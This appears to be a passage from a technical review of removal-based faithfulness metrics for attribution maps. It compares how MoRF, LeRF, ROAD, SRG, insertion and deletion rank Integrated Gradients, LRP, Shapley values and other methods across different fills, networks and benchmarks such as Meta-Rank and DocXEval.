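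*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* used ROAD to compare ten methods on ImageNet, nine of them Integrated Gradients or variants of it, although it describes the fill only as a "fixed imputer". It reports the MoRF and LeRF scores as well as the combined score, so we can check whether the two agree. The MoRF–LeRF correlation calculated from these scores is 0.31 for ResNet-18, 0.45 for VGG-16 and 0.54 for InceptionV3.

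Even this moderate agreement depends on two methods, the paper's own and one that integrates along a path from a blurred image to a sharp one. They take the top two places in both orders on all three networks. Among the other eight methods, the correlations are −0.33, −0.05 and 0.10. So here ROAD fairly clearly identifies the two best methods by its own standard, but it is almost no help in ranking the rest. For example, on ResNet-18, a variant called SAMP comes fourth of the ten under MoRF and last under LeRF.

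## Changing the fill and combining both removal orders

In the appendices to Rong and colleagues' paper, MoRF and LeRF agreed most when each order used a different kind of fill. Blücher and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 with three attribution methods on ImageNet photographs, removing patches rather than single pixels. One of their fills replaced the missing patches with patches from a random training image. Another used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to fill the gap with plausible content.

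| Rank | Training-image fill, MoRF | Training-image fill, LeRF | Diffusion fill, MoRF | Diffusion fill, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Saliency |

With either fill, the MoRF and LeRF rankings have a $\rho$ of −0.5, and Integrated Gradients ranks first under one removal order and last under the other. The four columns contain only two different rankings. MoRF with the training-image fill gives the same ranking as LeRF with the diffusion fill, and the other two columns match each other.

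### How much the network still recognises

To explain this pattern, Blücher and colleagues used their experiment with randomly removed patches, which involves no attribution method. The average area under the curve of the network's confidence in its original prediction is the R-OMS score, short for "reference-out-of-model-scope". For $n$ patches and a random order $\pi$,

$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\big(x^{\setminus \pi_{1:k}}\big)\right],$$

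where $\pi_{1:k}$ is the set of the first $k$ patches in that order. A high score means that the network still recognises the original class after losing much of the image.

The score follows the original class because the fill can make the network confident in a different one. If someone pastes parts of a duck photograph over a dog, for example, the network may become confident again, but in the class "duck". A score that tracked only the network's highest confidence would count this image as well-behaved.

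The choice of fill changed R-OMS the most, with a typical spread of 0.188, followed by the number of patches (0.074), the network (0.055) and the shape of the patches (0.037). The diffusion fill consistently scored highest. The training-image fill scored low because the pasted content conflicts with what remains of the original image, even though every pasted patch comes from a real photograph.

People cannot predict these scores by looking at the altered images. Two ResNet-50 networks responded very differently to mean-coloured patches. One, trained on heavily altered images, had learned to ignore blank areas and still predicted the right class when most of the photograph was covered.

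### Why one order tells more when the other tells less

Blücher and colleagues then ranked six attribution methods and a random ordering in 40 setups, one for each combination of five fills, four patch counts (from 25 to 5,000 per image) and the two ResNet-50 networks. The other three fills were the mean colour, a colour drawn from the same image, and simple inpainting from the surrounding pixels. All setups used 100 ImageNet photographs. The 40 setups produced 17 different rankings under MoRF and 23 under LeRF.

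Sorting the setups by R-OMS brought similar rankings together. The MoRF rankings all agreed where R-OMS was high, while the LeRF rankings agreed best at low to medium values. Blücher and colleagues also measured how close each ranking came to the most common one. This closeness correlated with R-OMS at 0.79 for MoRF but only 0.45 for LeRF, where the number of patches was a slightly better predictor (0.53). The most common ranking is a convenient reference, but it is not necessarily correct.

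The two orders behave differently because a probability must lie between 0 and 1. A random ordering has an expected area of R-OMS in both tests, so a useful map has to push the MoRF area below that level and the LeRF area above it:

$$\text{MoRF gain} = \text{R-OMS} - \text{MoRF} \le \text{R-OMS}, \qquad \text{LeRF gain} = \text{LeRF} - \text{R-OMS} \le 1 - \text{R-OMS}.$$

If random removal leaves an average probability of 0.1, even a perfect map can improve on it by at most 0.1 under MoRF, but by up to 0.9 under LeRF. The methods will then have similar MoRF areas, so small disturbances can change their ranking. If random removal leaves 0.7, the largest possible improvement is 0.7 under MoRF and 0.3 under LeRF.

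The measured gaps between methods fit this account. Across the 40 setups, the average gap correlated with R-OMS at 0.88 under MoRF and −0.92 under LeRF.

It also offers a way to resolve the conflict in the first table. MoRF should be the more informative order for the diffusion fill, which has a high R-OMS, and LeRF for the training-image fill, which has a low one. These two combinations are the table's middle columns, and in both, LRP ranks first, saliency second and Integrated Gradients third.

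### Adding the two gains

Rather than choose an order for every fill, Blücher and colleagues add the two gains, which gives the SRG:

$$\text{SRG} = (\text{LeRF} - \text{R-OMS}) + (\text{R-OMS} - \text{MoRF}) = \text{LeRF} - \text{MoRF}.$$

The random-removal curve cancels, and the upper limit is 1 regardless of the R-OMS. Few maps could come close to that limit, because a single patch would have to be enough on its own for the prediction, and removing that patch would have to destroy the prediction.

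SRG gave only seven different rankings across the 40 setups, and these differed by swaps between neighbouring methods low in the ranking. The scores also became steadier. For LRP, the variance across setups was 0.0005 for SRG, compared with 0.0110 for the MoRF gain and 0.0128 for the LeRF gain. These variances imply a correlation of about −0.98 between the two gains, so a fill that reduced one raised the other by almost as much.

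The rankings must have become more stable because the two areas were combined. The cancellation alone cannot explain it, since R-OMS is the same number for every attribution method within one setup, and subtracting it from every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The removal order with more room usually has larger gaps between methods, so it has more influence on the sum.

The shape of the holes may also contribute. Suppose one method's scattered holes disturb the network and lower the network's score by 0.05 in both orders. This improves the method's MoRF area and worsens its LeRF area, but cancels out in the difference between the two. Real disturbances may not be equal in both orders, so SRG can reduce the effect of the fill but may not remove it.

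Shapley values still score higher when they use the evaluator's fill, even after both removal orders are combined in the SRG. With 25 patches and the simple inpainting fill, Shapley values computed with the same fill had an SRG of 0.47, while those computed with the mean colour had 0.40. LRP scored 0.35, saliency 0.25 and Integrated Gradients 0.23. The 0.07 gain from sharing the fill was larger than the 0.02 difference between saliency and Integrated Gradients, although Shapley values beat LRP even without that gain.

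### Harsher fills and insertion's apparent stability

Picard and colleagues, whose linear-model argument also concerned the fill, tested a different range of fills on deep networks. They generated more than 20,000 explanations for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Both networks classify ImageNet photographs. The 11 fills were:

- constant colours: zero, a random colour, the median, and the mean of the data set or of the image;
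- uniform or normal random noise;
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole image or within a small area;
- versions of the image with a scrambled Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. One fill scrambles the strengths of the waves and the other their positions.

On the ResNet-50, the deletion ranking changed a lot depending on the fill, while the insertion ranking was much more stable. On the vision transformer, tested with nine fills, the deletion ranking was just as unreliable, and the insertion ranking was less stable than on the ResNet-50.

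Picard and colleagues do not consider insertion's stability an advantage. At each step, they measured the distance from the network's internal representation of the altered image to the nearest representation of a training image. By this measure, on average, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data.

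The difference comes from the shape of the curves. Most of the area under the deletion curve comes from the first few steps, when the image is still close to the real photograph, while the area under the insertion curve is spread over many half-restored images. Picard and colleagues suggest that the fill hardly affects the ranking because insertion gives the highest score to whichever map restores an image familiar to the network in the fewest steps.

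The 80% figure does not show which steps determine the ranking, because a ranking depends on where the methods' curves differ, not on where most of the area lies. Two insertion curves might coincide until 90% of the image has been restored. The ranking would then depend on nearly intact images, even if they contributed little to the total score. One could check this by measuring how much each step contributes to the differences between methods.

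R-OMS suggests another explanation for the stable insertion rankings. Noise and scrambled images probably leave little for the network to recognise after random removal, so insertion, which uses the same images as LeRF, would have more room than deletion to separate the methods. But this assumes a bounded score, and Picard and colleagues define both metrics on the logit, which is unbounded.

### Removing information without leaving the distribution

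Picard and colleagues argue that a good fill should remove the information in a region while keeping the image close to the training distribution. They measured removal by how far the logits fell. Among the existing fills, those that removed more information also moved the images further from the training data. The ResNet-50 also confidently assigned a class to most of the images they made entirely of fill, so the fill itself often gave the network information.

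Inpainting, by contrast, can restore what was removed. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a correct attribution map marks the snow as important, and the deletion test removes it. When the inpainting model paints the snow back, the network's score barely drops and the map looks unfaithful.

This example also weakens the case that a high R-OMS indicates a reliable fill. A fill that reconstructed every missing patch perfectly would have the highest possible R-OMS, but every map would then get the same MoRF area, making the test useless. R-OMS can be high either because the network is robust to missing patches or because the fill has restored the evidence, and the score alone doesn't show which.

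Blücher and colleagues have some evidence that restored content is not the main reason for the diffusion fill's high score. A vision transformer can leave patches out instead of filling them. When they did this, the R-OMS was close to the diffusion fill's, and the network's internal activations were similar. However, they chose the patches at random. If a map singles out all the snow, the generator is much more likely to restore exactly what the network used.

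Picard and colleagues instead propose a fill that depends on the network but not on the image. They search for an image that produces zero activation in the network's second-to-last layer, so that only the constants in the last layer affect the output. To keep the result somewhat natural, they fix the strengths $r$ of its waves at the average for the data set and adjust only their positions, or phases, $\varphi$:

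$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; \big\lVert h\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the network up to that layer and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. Nine networks produced visibly different fills, which supports the claim that no single image is empty for all of them.

This fill removed information more effectively than the others while staying closer to the training data. However, the search may not find the best image, and a photograph with pieces of the fill pasted in still has unnatural seams. The comparison also shows only that the fill has these two desirable properties, not that it ranks attribution methods more accurately.

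### Are SRG rankings stable?

Picard and colleagues also tested SRG with 10 fills and 12 attribution methods on the ResNet-50. They found that its rankings still depended on the fill and described it as no more stable than deletion and insertion. They attributed Blücher and colleagues' better result to milder fills that remove less information.

| | Blücher and colleagues | Picard and colleagues |
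|---|---|---|
| Networks | Two ResNet-50s with different training | One ResNet-50 |
| Data | 100 photographs | 14,000 explanations |
| Attribution methods | Six, plus a random ordering | 12 |
| Unit of removal | Patches, 25 to 5,000 per image | Pixels |
| Fills | Mean colour, colour from the image, training image, two kinds of inpainting | Ten, mostly constant colours, noise and scrambled images |
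| Network output | Probability | Logit |
| SRG result | Seven rankings in 40 setups | A plot of rankings that change with the fill |

The milder-fill explanation is plausible for the two kinds of inpainting, but it does not fit the training-image fill, which made the network's confidence fall steeply. Both studies also used the mean colour as a fill. Picard and colleagues inferred the cause from the difference between the two lists of fills but did not test it. They could test it with their existing scores by checking whether SRG rankings agree better among their milder fills than among their harsher ones.

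The amount of disagreement is also hard to compare. Seven entries can be ordered in 5,040 ways and 12 in about 479 million, so near-ties will produce more distinct rankings in the larger test even if the metric is equally good. Picard and colleagues report no rank correlations. Their comparison with "deletion and insertion" is also ambiguous, because they had found insertion fairly stable on this kind of network.

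Removing patches instead of single pixels may account for some of the difference. Blücher and colleagues averaged every map within each patch before ranking, which smooths out the speckle of gradient-based maps and makes the removed regions similar in shape across methods. Removing single pixels preserves those differences, so the choice of fill can more easily affect how maps with different textures score.

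Using logits rather than probabilities may also matter. Probabilities are bounded, so when MoRF has less room to vary, LeRF has more, which helps keep their combination steady. Logits are unbounded, so if a harsh fill drives some of them far below zero, the resulting differences in MoRF can outweigh everything LeRF contributes.

Deciding between these explanations would require scoring a single set of maps and photographs with all the fills from both studies. Each fill would be run with both patches and pixels, and with both probabilities and logits. The test should report the average rank correlation between fills and how much it varies when the photographs are resampled. If SRG rankings became inconsistent under noise and scrambling even with patches and probabilities, Picard and colleagues would be right about the cause. If they became inconsistent only with pixels or logits, the milder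 fills would not be the cause.

### The combined score in use

Researchers still use the combined score, although this dispute is unresolved. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports it as DiffID, alongside separate insertion and deletion scores. *READ* (2026), which explains video classifiers, summarises each method by insertion minus deletion and also plots the two curves separately. One of its two tests replaces regions with the clip's average colour. The other needs no fill because it drops the regions from the sequence the model processes.

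Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, evaluated a new attribution method mainly by the LeRF area minus the MoRF area. The method explains VMamba, an image classifier that scans a picture as several sequences. They compared it with MambaLRP, a version of LRP for such models, on 1,000 photographs. With a mean-colour fill, the new method led 4.16 to 3.88 on the smaller of two networks and 3.81 to 3.72 on the larger. These scores can exceed 1 because they use logits.

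On the larger network, the two removal orders favored different methods, which the combined score does not show. The new method did better under MoRF (3.85 against 4.00, where lower is better), but MambaLRP did better under LeRF (7.72 against 7.66, where higher is better). The new method had the better combined score because its lead under MoRF was larger than MambaLRP's lead under LeRF.

With a blurred fill, the lead shrank on both networks. Kakati and Puhan concluded that their method was no worse than MambaLRP on the smaller network and equivalent to it on the larger one. They had chosen the settings of both methods using the combined score with the mean-colour fill, on a separate set of 1,000 photographs. This kept the settings from being tailored to the test images, but they could still have been tailored to the mean-colour fill.

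Their results also show that matching a method's baseline to the test's fill does not always help. When the test used the mean colour as its fill, Integrated Gradients scored only 0.42 on the smaller network with a mean-colour baseline, but 2.54 with a random-noise baseline. Matching helps for linear models, and Blücher and colleagues found that it helps for Shapley values, but with a deep network it can lower the score.

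### Training explainers on the score

Two papers from 2026 go further and train a network to produce maps that score well. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, optimise deletion and insertion themselves. The obstacle is that both metrics depend on sorting the pixels, and sorting gives no useful gradient, because a small change in an attribution usually leaves the order as it was. Their method works around this as follows:

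1. The explainer network produces a map.
2. A smooth approximation of sorting turns the map into a table of weights, which say how strongly each region belongs at each rank.
3. Adding up the weights for the first $k$ ranks gives a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1.
4. The soft mask blends the photograph with the fill, and the classifier scores the blended images.
5. The gradient of the resulting deletion and insertion areas flows back through the mask and updates the explainer.

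*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* trains its explainer, Ra-NEM, by keeping the top $k$ pixels for random values of $k$ and rewarding a high probability for the original class. This objective matches the insertion metric. The paper argues that good deletion scores follow automatically, but its formula for the deletion curve removes the lowest-ranked pixels first (LeRF). The argument therefore does not extend to MoRF, and the film review with "awful" and "dreadful" shows that the best order for one can be wrong for the other.

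Ra-NEM's final score is insertion with a blurred fill minus deletion with a zero fill. Because the fills differ, the random-removal curves do not cancel, and a random map may not score 0. On a given network, this offset is the same for every method, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Ra-NEM, which is trained on this score, came first on three of four networks but fifth on VGG-16, where it scored 0.395 against 0.532 for RISE. Ra-NEM predicts each map in one pass and can be wrong on an individual image, whereas RISE queries the classifier thousands of times for each image.

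Ra-NEM's lead also depends on the fill. On ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, it beat RISE by 0.199 when both curves used zero and by 0.063 when both used blur. It stayed ahead of RISE and Integrated Gradients with all three fills, but it had been trained on the same three. A version trained only with noise did almost as well on the standard blur-and-zero score (0.465 against 0.468), so the lead probably doesn't come from memorising particular fills.

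The training method of Schinagl and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that a high combined score is the same as faithfulness. It has to suppress "pixel-level shortcut artifacts", partly by ranking whole regions and by varying the grid that divides the image. Without such limits, an explainer could probably learn to pick out scattered pixels whose replacement confuses the classifier, much like an adversarial attack, and the map with the best score would then not be the one its designers want. One could reply that ranking regions merely tests larger features, as the patches of Blücher and colleagues do, but the designers still have to choose the size of those features by some standard other than the score.

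When an explainer is trained on the score, a high score shows that the training worked. It is weaker evidence that the explainer describes the network better than a method such as Grad-CAM, which was not trained on it. Comparing the two requires a measure that was not used in training. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* includes one such check, which replaces the classifier's weights with random ones. Ra-NEM's maps before and after had a rank correlation of only 0.051, so they depend on what the classifier has learned. The paper also measures how much of an image one must remove to change the predicted class. On a ResNet-50, this was 16.8% for Ra-NEM and 24.2% for RISE. This check is less independent because it is another removal test and its fill, zero, was one of the three used in training.

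## Benchmarks across many methods, models and data sets

Most of the conflicts described so far were observed on one or two networks at a time. Three larger comparisons give a better idea of how common such conflicts are, but they reach different conclusions about MoRF and LeRF. Gevaert and colleagues, in a comparison first posted in 2022, call the two largely redundant. Duan and colleagues found no strong agreement between them. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, found strong agreement on models that process documents. These results differ partly because the studies correlated different things.

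### Agreement over images

Gevaert and colleagues scored 14 attribution methods (their table lists 17) on eight image data sets, from 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs. They used a small convolutional network for the two simplest data sets and ResNets for the other six, and took 256 correctly classified images from each data set. Their metrics included deletion and insertion in both orders, Sensitivity-n, two forms of infidelity, and IROF, which removes whole segments of an image instead of single pixels.

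For each attribution method, they computed Spearman's $\rho$ between two metrics across the images, then averaged the results over the methods. Like Tomsett and colleagues, they therefore compared rankings of images rather than rankings of methods. Most correlations were low, and the pattern was similar for small, medium and large images.

Noise probably accounts for some of this. Sensitivity-n tests 100 random groups of pixels, a tiny sample of the possible groups in a large photograph, so repeating the test on the same map gives a different score. If half the variance of a metric is noise, its ordinary correlation with a noise-free metric cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, even if both measure the same thing. Gevaert and colleagues removed random groups of segments instead of pixels, which made the scores much more repeatable on the three data sets of large photographs.

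The main exception to the low correlations was the pair MoRF and LeRF, which were strongly negatively correlated. Gevaert and colleagues concluded that the two metrics contain largely the same information, so an evaluator can save time by running only one.

The negative correlation could mean either that the metrics agree or that they conflict, depending on whether Gevaert and colleagues reversed the MoRF areas before calculating it. A low MoRF area and a high LeRF area are both good, so a negative correlation between the raw areas means that the metrics agree. But raw areas should tend to rise together, because some images start with a much higher logit than others. Suppose one image starts at 20 and has areas of 14 under MoRF and 18 under LeRF, while another starts at 10 and has areas of 7 and 9. The correlation is positive. If we reverse the MoRF areas so that higher is better for both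 metrics, the correlation becomes negative, which now means that the metrics conflict. Gevaert and colleagues do not mention reversing any scores when they describe the calculation. If they did reverse the MoRF areas, their result would match the conflict that Tomsett and colleagues found.

Even perfect agreement over images would not justify dropping one of the two orders. In this invented example, two attribution methods explain the same three photographs:

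| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, MoRF area (low is good) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Method B, MoRF area (low is good) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Method A, LeRF area (high is good) | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Method B, LeRF area (high is good) | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 |

For each method, MoRF and LeRF rank the photographs in the same order, from photo 1 down to photo 3. But A scores better than B on every photograph under MoRF and worse on every photograph under LeRF, so running only one test would not reveal the conflict.

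The same caution applies to the choice of fill. On ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues found these correlations between versions of a metric that differed only in the fill:

| Metric | Mean colour and blur | Mean colour and random | Blur and random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, MoRF | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Deletion, LeRF | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, top-ranked pixels first | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
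| IROF, top-ranked segments first | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

They concluded that different fills mostly give redundant information. These figures can be high even if the fill changes which method ranks first, as it did for Blücher and colleagues and Picard and colleagues. Insertion was also the metric most affected by random fill here, whereas Picard and colleagues found it more stable than deletion. This is likely because the 15% cutoff means insertion is scored on images that are mostly fill.

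### Agreement that does not carry over to the next data set

The correlations between metrics looked similar across data sets, but the results for individual attribution methods differed. On the handwritten digits, most methods beat random maps on nearly every metric. On Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing images of the same size, the Grad-CAM family, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and several others did clearly worse than the rest, although the network architecture was the same.

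The ranking of two related methods, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, changed with the data set. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. DeepSHAP averages this comparison over many references, which takes much more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP gave the better map for 60 to 80% of the images on most metrics. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller, and on the handwritten digits DeepLIFT gave the better map for a majority of images on almost all metrics. The ranking changed even though the metrics largely agreed within each data set, so agreement among metrics on one data set does not show which method to use on another.

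One split recurred on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and all three data sets of large photographs. Methods with coarse maps, such as the Grad-CAM family and those that score whole segments, did better on some metrics, while fine-grained methods such as DeepLIFT did better on others. Grad-CAM also accounted for most of the reversal that Kasmi and colleagues found between insertion and deletion. Gevaert and colleagues suggest the two kinds of map may need different tests. That would avoid some conflicts but leave no common scale for choosing between a coarse map and a fine one.

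### Eight methods in 26 test cases

Duan and colleagues ranked attribution methods rather than images, which bears more directly on which method ranks highest. They tested saliency, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, DeepLIFT, LRP, Deconvolution and Guided Grad-CAM. Deconvolution traces activations back through the network and passes on only positive signals, and Guided Grad-CAM combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The models were six convolutional networks, and the data sets were ImageNet, Food-101, Places-365 (scenes) and NWPU-RESISC45 (aerial and satellite images in 45 classes). They used 13 of the 24 possible pairs of network and data set and tested each under MoRF and LeRF, which makes 26 cases.

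For nine of the pairs (three networks on three data sets), they computed Spearman's $\rho$ between the rankings of the eight methods. They call a correlation strong above 0.8, moderate from 0.6 to 0.8 and weak below 0.6.

| What changed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network, with the same data set and removal order | 2 of 18 |
| The data set, with the same architecture and removal order | 5 of 18 |
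| The removal order, with the same network and data set | 0 of 9 |

Both strong correlations in the first row are between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on Food-101, one for each removal order. Some methods' ranks changed a lot with the model or data set. Under MoRF on ImageNet, LRP was the worst method for Inception-v4 but did much better for ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Guided Backpropagation did very well for VGG-19 on ImageNet but ranked third from last for the same model on Food-101.

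The threshold of 0.8 is fairly strict. With eight methods, if the top method drops to fifth place and the four below it each move up one, the squared rank differences sum to 16 + 4 = 20, so $\rho = 1 - 120/504 \approx 0.76$, which counts as moderate. Duan and colleagues show each correlation only as one of three colours, so their result rules out close agreement between MoRF and LeRF in these nine cases but doesn't show how often the rankings were unrelated or reversed.

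Only the last row of the table shows a conflict between metrics in the strict sense, because it is the only row where both tests score the same maps of the same network. In the other rows, the differences in ranking may be correct. LRP's rules could work well on one architecture and fail on another, and a good metric would then give LRP a different rank on each. Duan and colleagues treat all three kinds of change as inconsistency in evaluation. They amount to the same problem for someone choosing a method from published results, since a ranking from one network is a poor guide to the next, but they are different problems for someone asking whether a metric works.

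The rankings were much steadier within a single training run. Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 at epochs 50, 100, 150 and 200 of training on the aerial images. Under both MoRF and LeRF, the ranking at epoch 200 differed only slightly from those at epochs 100 and 150, and somewhat more from the one at epoch 50. Duan and colleagues report similar stability for Inception-v4 on the same data and for ResNet-18 on Food-101.

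This suggests that the differences between networks are not just measurement noise. The test is mild, though, because the learning rate shrinks during training, which leaves the later checkpoints nearly identical. Retraining the same architecture from a different random start would be a harder test. If the rankings then changed as much as they do between architectures, even a statement like "this method is best for ResNet-18" would be too general. Stability also doesn't show that a metric is accurate, since a biased metric can be just as stable.

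### How Meta-Rank combines the rankings

Because the 26 rankings differ, Duan and colleagues merge them into one leaderboard, which they call Meta-Rank. For each pair of methods $p$ and $q$, let $P_{pq}$ be the fraction of cases in which $p$ ranks above $q$. Each method gets a score $\kappa$, chosen so that the difference between two scores matches the log-odds of winning:

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P_{pq}}{1-P_{pq}}.$$

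Eight methods form 28 pairs, so there are 28 equations for eight unknown scores, and in general no set of scores satisfies them all. The published scores add up to zero apart from rounding, which fits the usual least-squares compromise. In that solution, each score is the sum of a method's log-odds against the other seven, divided by eight:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{q \ne p}\log\frac{P_{pq}}{1-P_{pq}}.$$

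| Method | Meta-Rank score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Saliency | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

The gap of 0.25 between the top two gives odds of about 1.28 to 1, so gradient times input would be expected to beat Integrated Gradients in 56% of cases (14 or 15 of the 26), which is close to a tie. DeepLIFT is further behind and would be expected to lose to Integrated Gradients in about 19 cases.

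With natural logarithms and the least-squares solution, Deconvolution's published score means it must have lost all 26 cases to at least one method, which makes the log-odds minus infinity. If it had lost 25 of the 26 cases to every other method, each log-odds would be $-\ln 25 \approx -3.22$ and its score would be −2.82, but the published score is lower. Duan and colleagues presumably used some large finite number in place of infinity, but they do not state which. Depending on that number, beating Deconvolution in 26 cases instead of 25 could add more to a method's score than the 0.25 that separates first place from second.

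The larger problem with merging the rankings is that it hides the conflict between them. Suppose method A beats method B in all 13 MoRF cases and loses to it in all 13 LeRF cases. Then $P_{AB} = 0.5$ and the log-odds are 0, the same result as for two methods that are equally good at everything. A user who cares only about MoRF would want to know that A always wins there.

The mix of cases also affects the result. The aerial images supply ten of the 26 cases, because Duan and colleagues trained five networks on them, while Places-365 supplies four. Each case counts equally, so a method that suits aerial images has an advantage whether or not it works well on photographs of scenes.

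Duan and colleagues hope that a more varied set of cases will cancel out the bias from removing pixels. This should work for errors that raise a method's score in some cases and lower it in others, but it won't work for an error that always goes in the same direction. If their way of removing pixels inflates the scores of fine-grained maps on most networks, adding more networks makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

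### Does ROAD help on more varied models?

Duan and colleagues also used ROAD's linear fill to repeat the tests of ResNet-18 on the aerial images and Inception-v4 on Food-101, each under MoRF and LeRF. They found no strong correlation between any two of the four resulting rankings and concluded that ROAD alone is not enough to make results consistent across cases.

Four rankings form six pairs, but only two of these pairs compare MoRF with LeRF on the same network and data set. Only those two test whether the fill makes the MoRF and LeRF rankings agree more. The other four pairs differ in both network and data set. Rong and colleagues designed the fill to reduce leakage in tests of the same network, and their argument doesn't imply that different networks should produce the same ranking. By the standard used here, even the CIFAR-10 result offered in support of ROAD would count as moderate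 agreement at best.

The accuracy curves are more damaging. For Inception-v4 on Food-101, Duan and colleagues found that LRP was the best method under MoRF and the worst under LeRF, even with the linear fill. For several methods, including Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT, removing the lowest-ranked pixels first reduced accuracy faster than removing the highest-ranked first, so these methods would score better with their rankings reversed.

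Duan and colleagues regard this as a fault of ROAD and left the linear fill out of their benchmark. But the three methods they name rank highest on their leaderboard, which uses ordinary pixel removal, and score very poorly with the linear fill on at least some networks. The linear fill could be misleading, or ordinary removal could score these methods too highly, and the benchmark can't show which. Negative attributions may also contribute, since all three methods produce them. Rerunning the test with the signs dropped would show how much of the effect comes from negative values.

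### Strong agreement on models that read documents

Saifullah and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods and 17 metrics on eight data sets of scanned documents. The tasks were to classify a page, label the words on a form or receipt, and answer questions about a document. Of the four models, BERT and RoBERTa use only the text, LiLT also uses the layout, and LayoutLMv3 uses both plus the page image.

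Not all the metrics measure faithfulness. For those that do, Saifullah and colleagues computed Spearman's $\rho$ between the rankings of the attribution methods:

- AOPC, the area between the MoRF and LeRF curves (SRG), sufficiency, faithfulness estimation and faithfulness correlation agreed strongly with one another. Faithfulness estimation is the single-feature correlation, and faithfulness correlation uses random groups of features instead.
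- Sensitivity-n had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with the others.
- Monotonicity correlation, which compares the size of an attribution with the size of the change in output, agreed weakly with faithfulness estimation only.
- Infidelity and monotonicity agreed with nothing.

The pattern was much the same for all three tasks. The result is more encouraging than those on images, but the five metrics that agree are not independent, because they all replace the same groups of features (whole words or image patches) with the same fill.

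Some of the metrics even share the same numbers. Saifullah and colleagues compute sufficiency in a similar way to AOPC, but while adding the top-ranked features to an empty input, which is the LeRF run in reverse. If sufficiency is the average shortfall from $f(x)$, then over a full run

$$\text{AOPC} - \text{Sufficiency} = \text{LeRF} - \text{MoRF} = \text{SRG}.$$

Because SRG is the difference between AOPC and sufficiency, it adds no information to them. Even if the two were uncorrelated and varied equally across methods, each would have an absolute Pearson correlation of about 0.7 with SRG.

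The agreement between AOPC and sufficiency is more informative, because one removes the top-ranked features and the other keeps them, and these two tests often conflict on image classifiers. Two differences in the set-up may explain why they agree here. The runs continue until every feature is gone, so early stopping cannot cause conflicts. Saifullah and colleagues also sum each attribution map within words and patches before scoring it, which removes the contrast between coarse and fine maps. The document models may also combine evidence from different words more additively than image classifiers combine pixels, and the two metrics must agree when the score is fully additive.

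In *DocXEval*, Sensitivity-n uses the same kind of random groups and the same fill as faithfulness correlation, and differs mainly in how it combines the results. It takes the squared error between a group's total attribution and the drop in the model's output, so doubling every attribution changes its score but not the faithfulness correlation. This difference alone seems to be enough to reduce agreement from strong to moderate. Gevaert and colleagues use the name Sensitivity-n for a different metric, a correlation that corresponds to what Saifullah and colleagues call faithfulness correlation.

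### Metrics that agree with nothing

Saifullah and colleagues judge infidelity and monotonicity unreliable in this setting. Monotonicity adds features from the least to the most important, 1% at a time, and gives a score of 1 only if the model's output never falls. Even if the output had an independent 95% chance of not falling at each of 100 steps, a run would score 1 only 0.6% of the time. Almost every method therefore scored 0 almost every time, and the scores vary too little to show whether monotonicity agrees with other metrics.

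Infidelity is harder to judge. Its raw scores were nearly identical for all the methods except the two based on attention, so here too there was little to rank. Its lack of correlation with the other metrics would not by itself make it wrong, since infidelity and deletion can conflict even on a linear model. It was also the only one of these metrics to add random noise directly to the inputs instead of replacing words and patches with the fill, and a metric that uses a different procedure from the rest will tend to disagree with them whether or not it is right.

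### The winner and the shared fill

*DocXEval* found Occlusion the most faithful method overall, followed by raw attention, Feature Ablation (which removes each word or patch once) and Integrated Gradients. The metrics grouped features and filled in removed ones in the same way as the attribution methods. Faithfulness estimation compares attributions with the effects of removing features, and Feature Ablation's scores are those same effects, apart from a rescaling for long words. Unsurprisingly, Occlusion and Feature Ablation beat the other methods by a wide margin on that metric.

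Sharing the fill can't be the whole explanation, because raw attention uses no fill and still ranked second. A fairer test would give the metrics a different fill from the one the attribution methods use. Saifullah and colleagues chose their fills by replacing between 10% and 80% of the features at random and keeping the option that hurt the model's performance least, reasoning that a larger drop probably reflects unfamiliar inputs. They could rerun the metrics with the second-best option. If Occlusion stayed first and the five metrics still agreed, both findings would be much stronger.

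The *DocXEval* results also conflict with Meta-Rank. Gradient times input ranked first on the Meta-Rank leaderboard, but it and DeepLIFT were among the lowest-ranked methods on most metrics in *DocXEval*. The two benchmarks use different models, features and fills, so their results don't refute each other, but neither supports a general recommendation.

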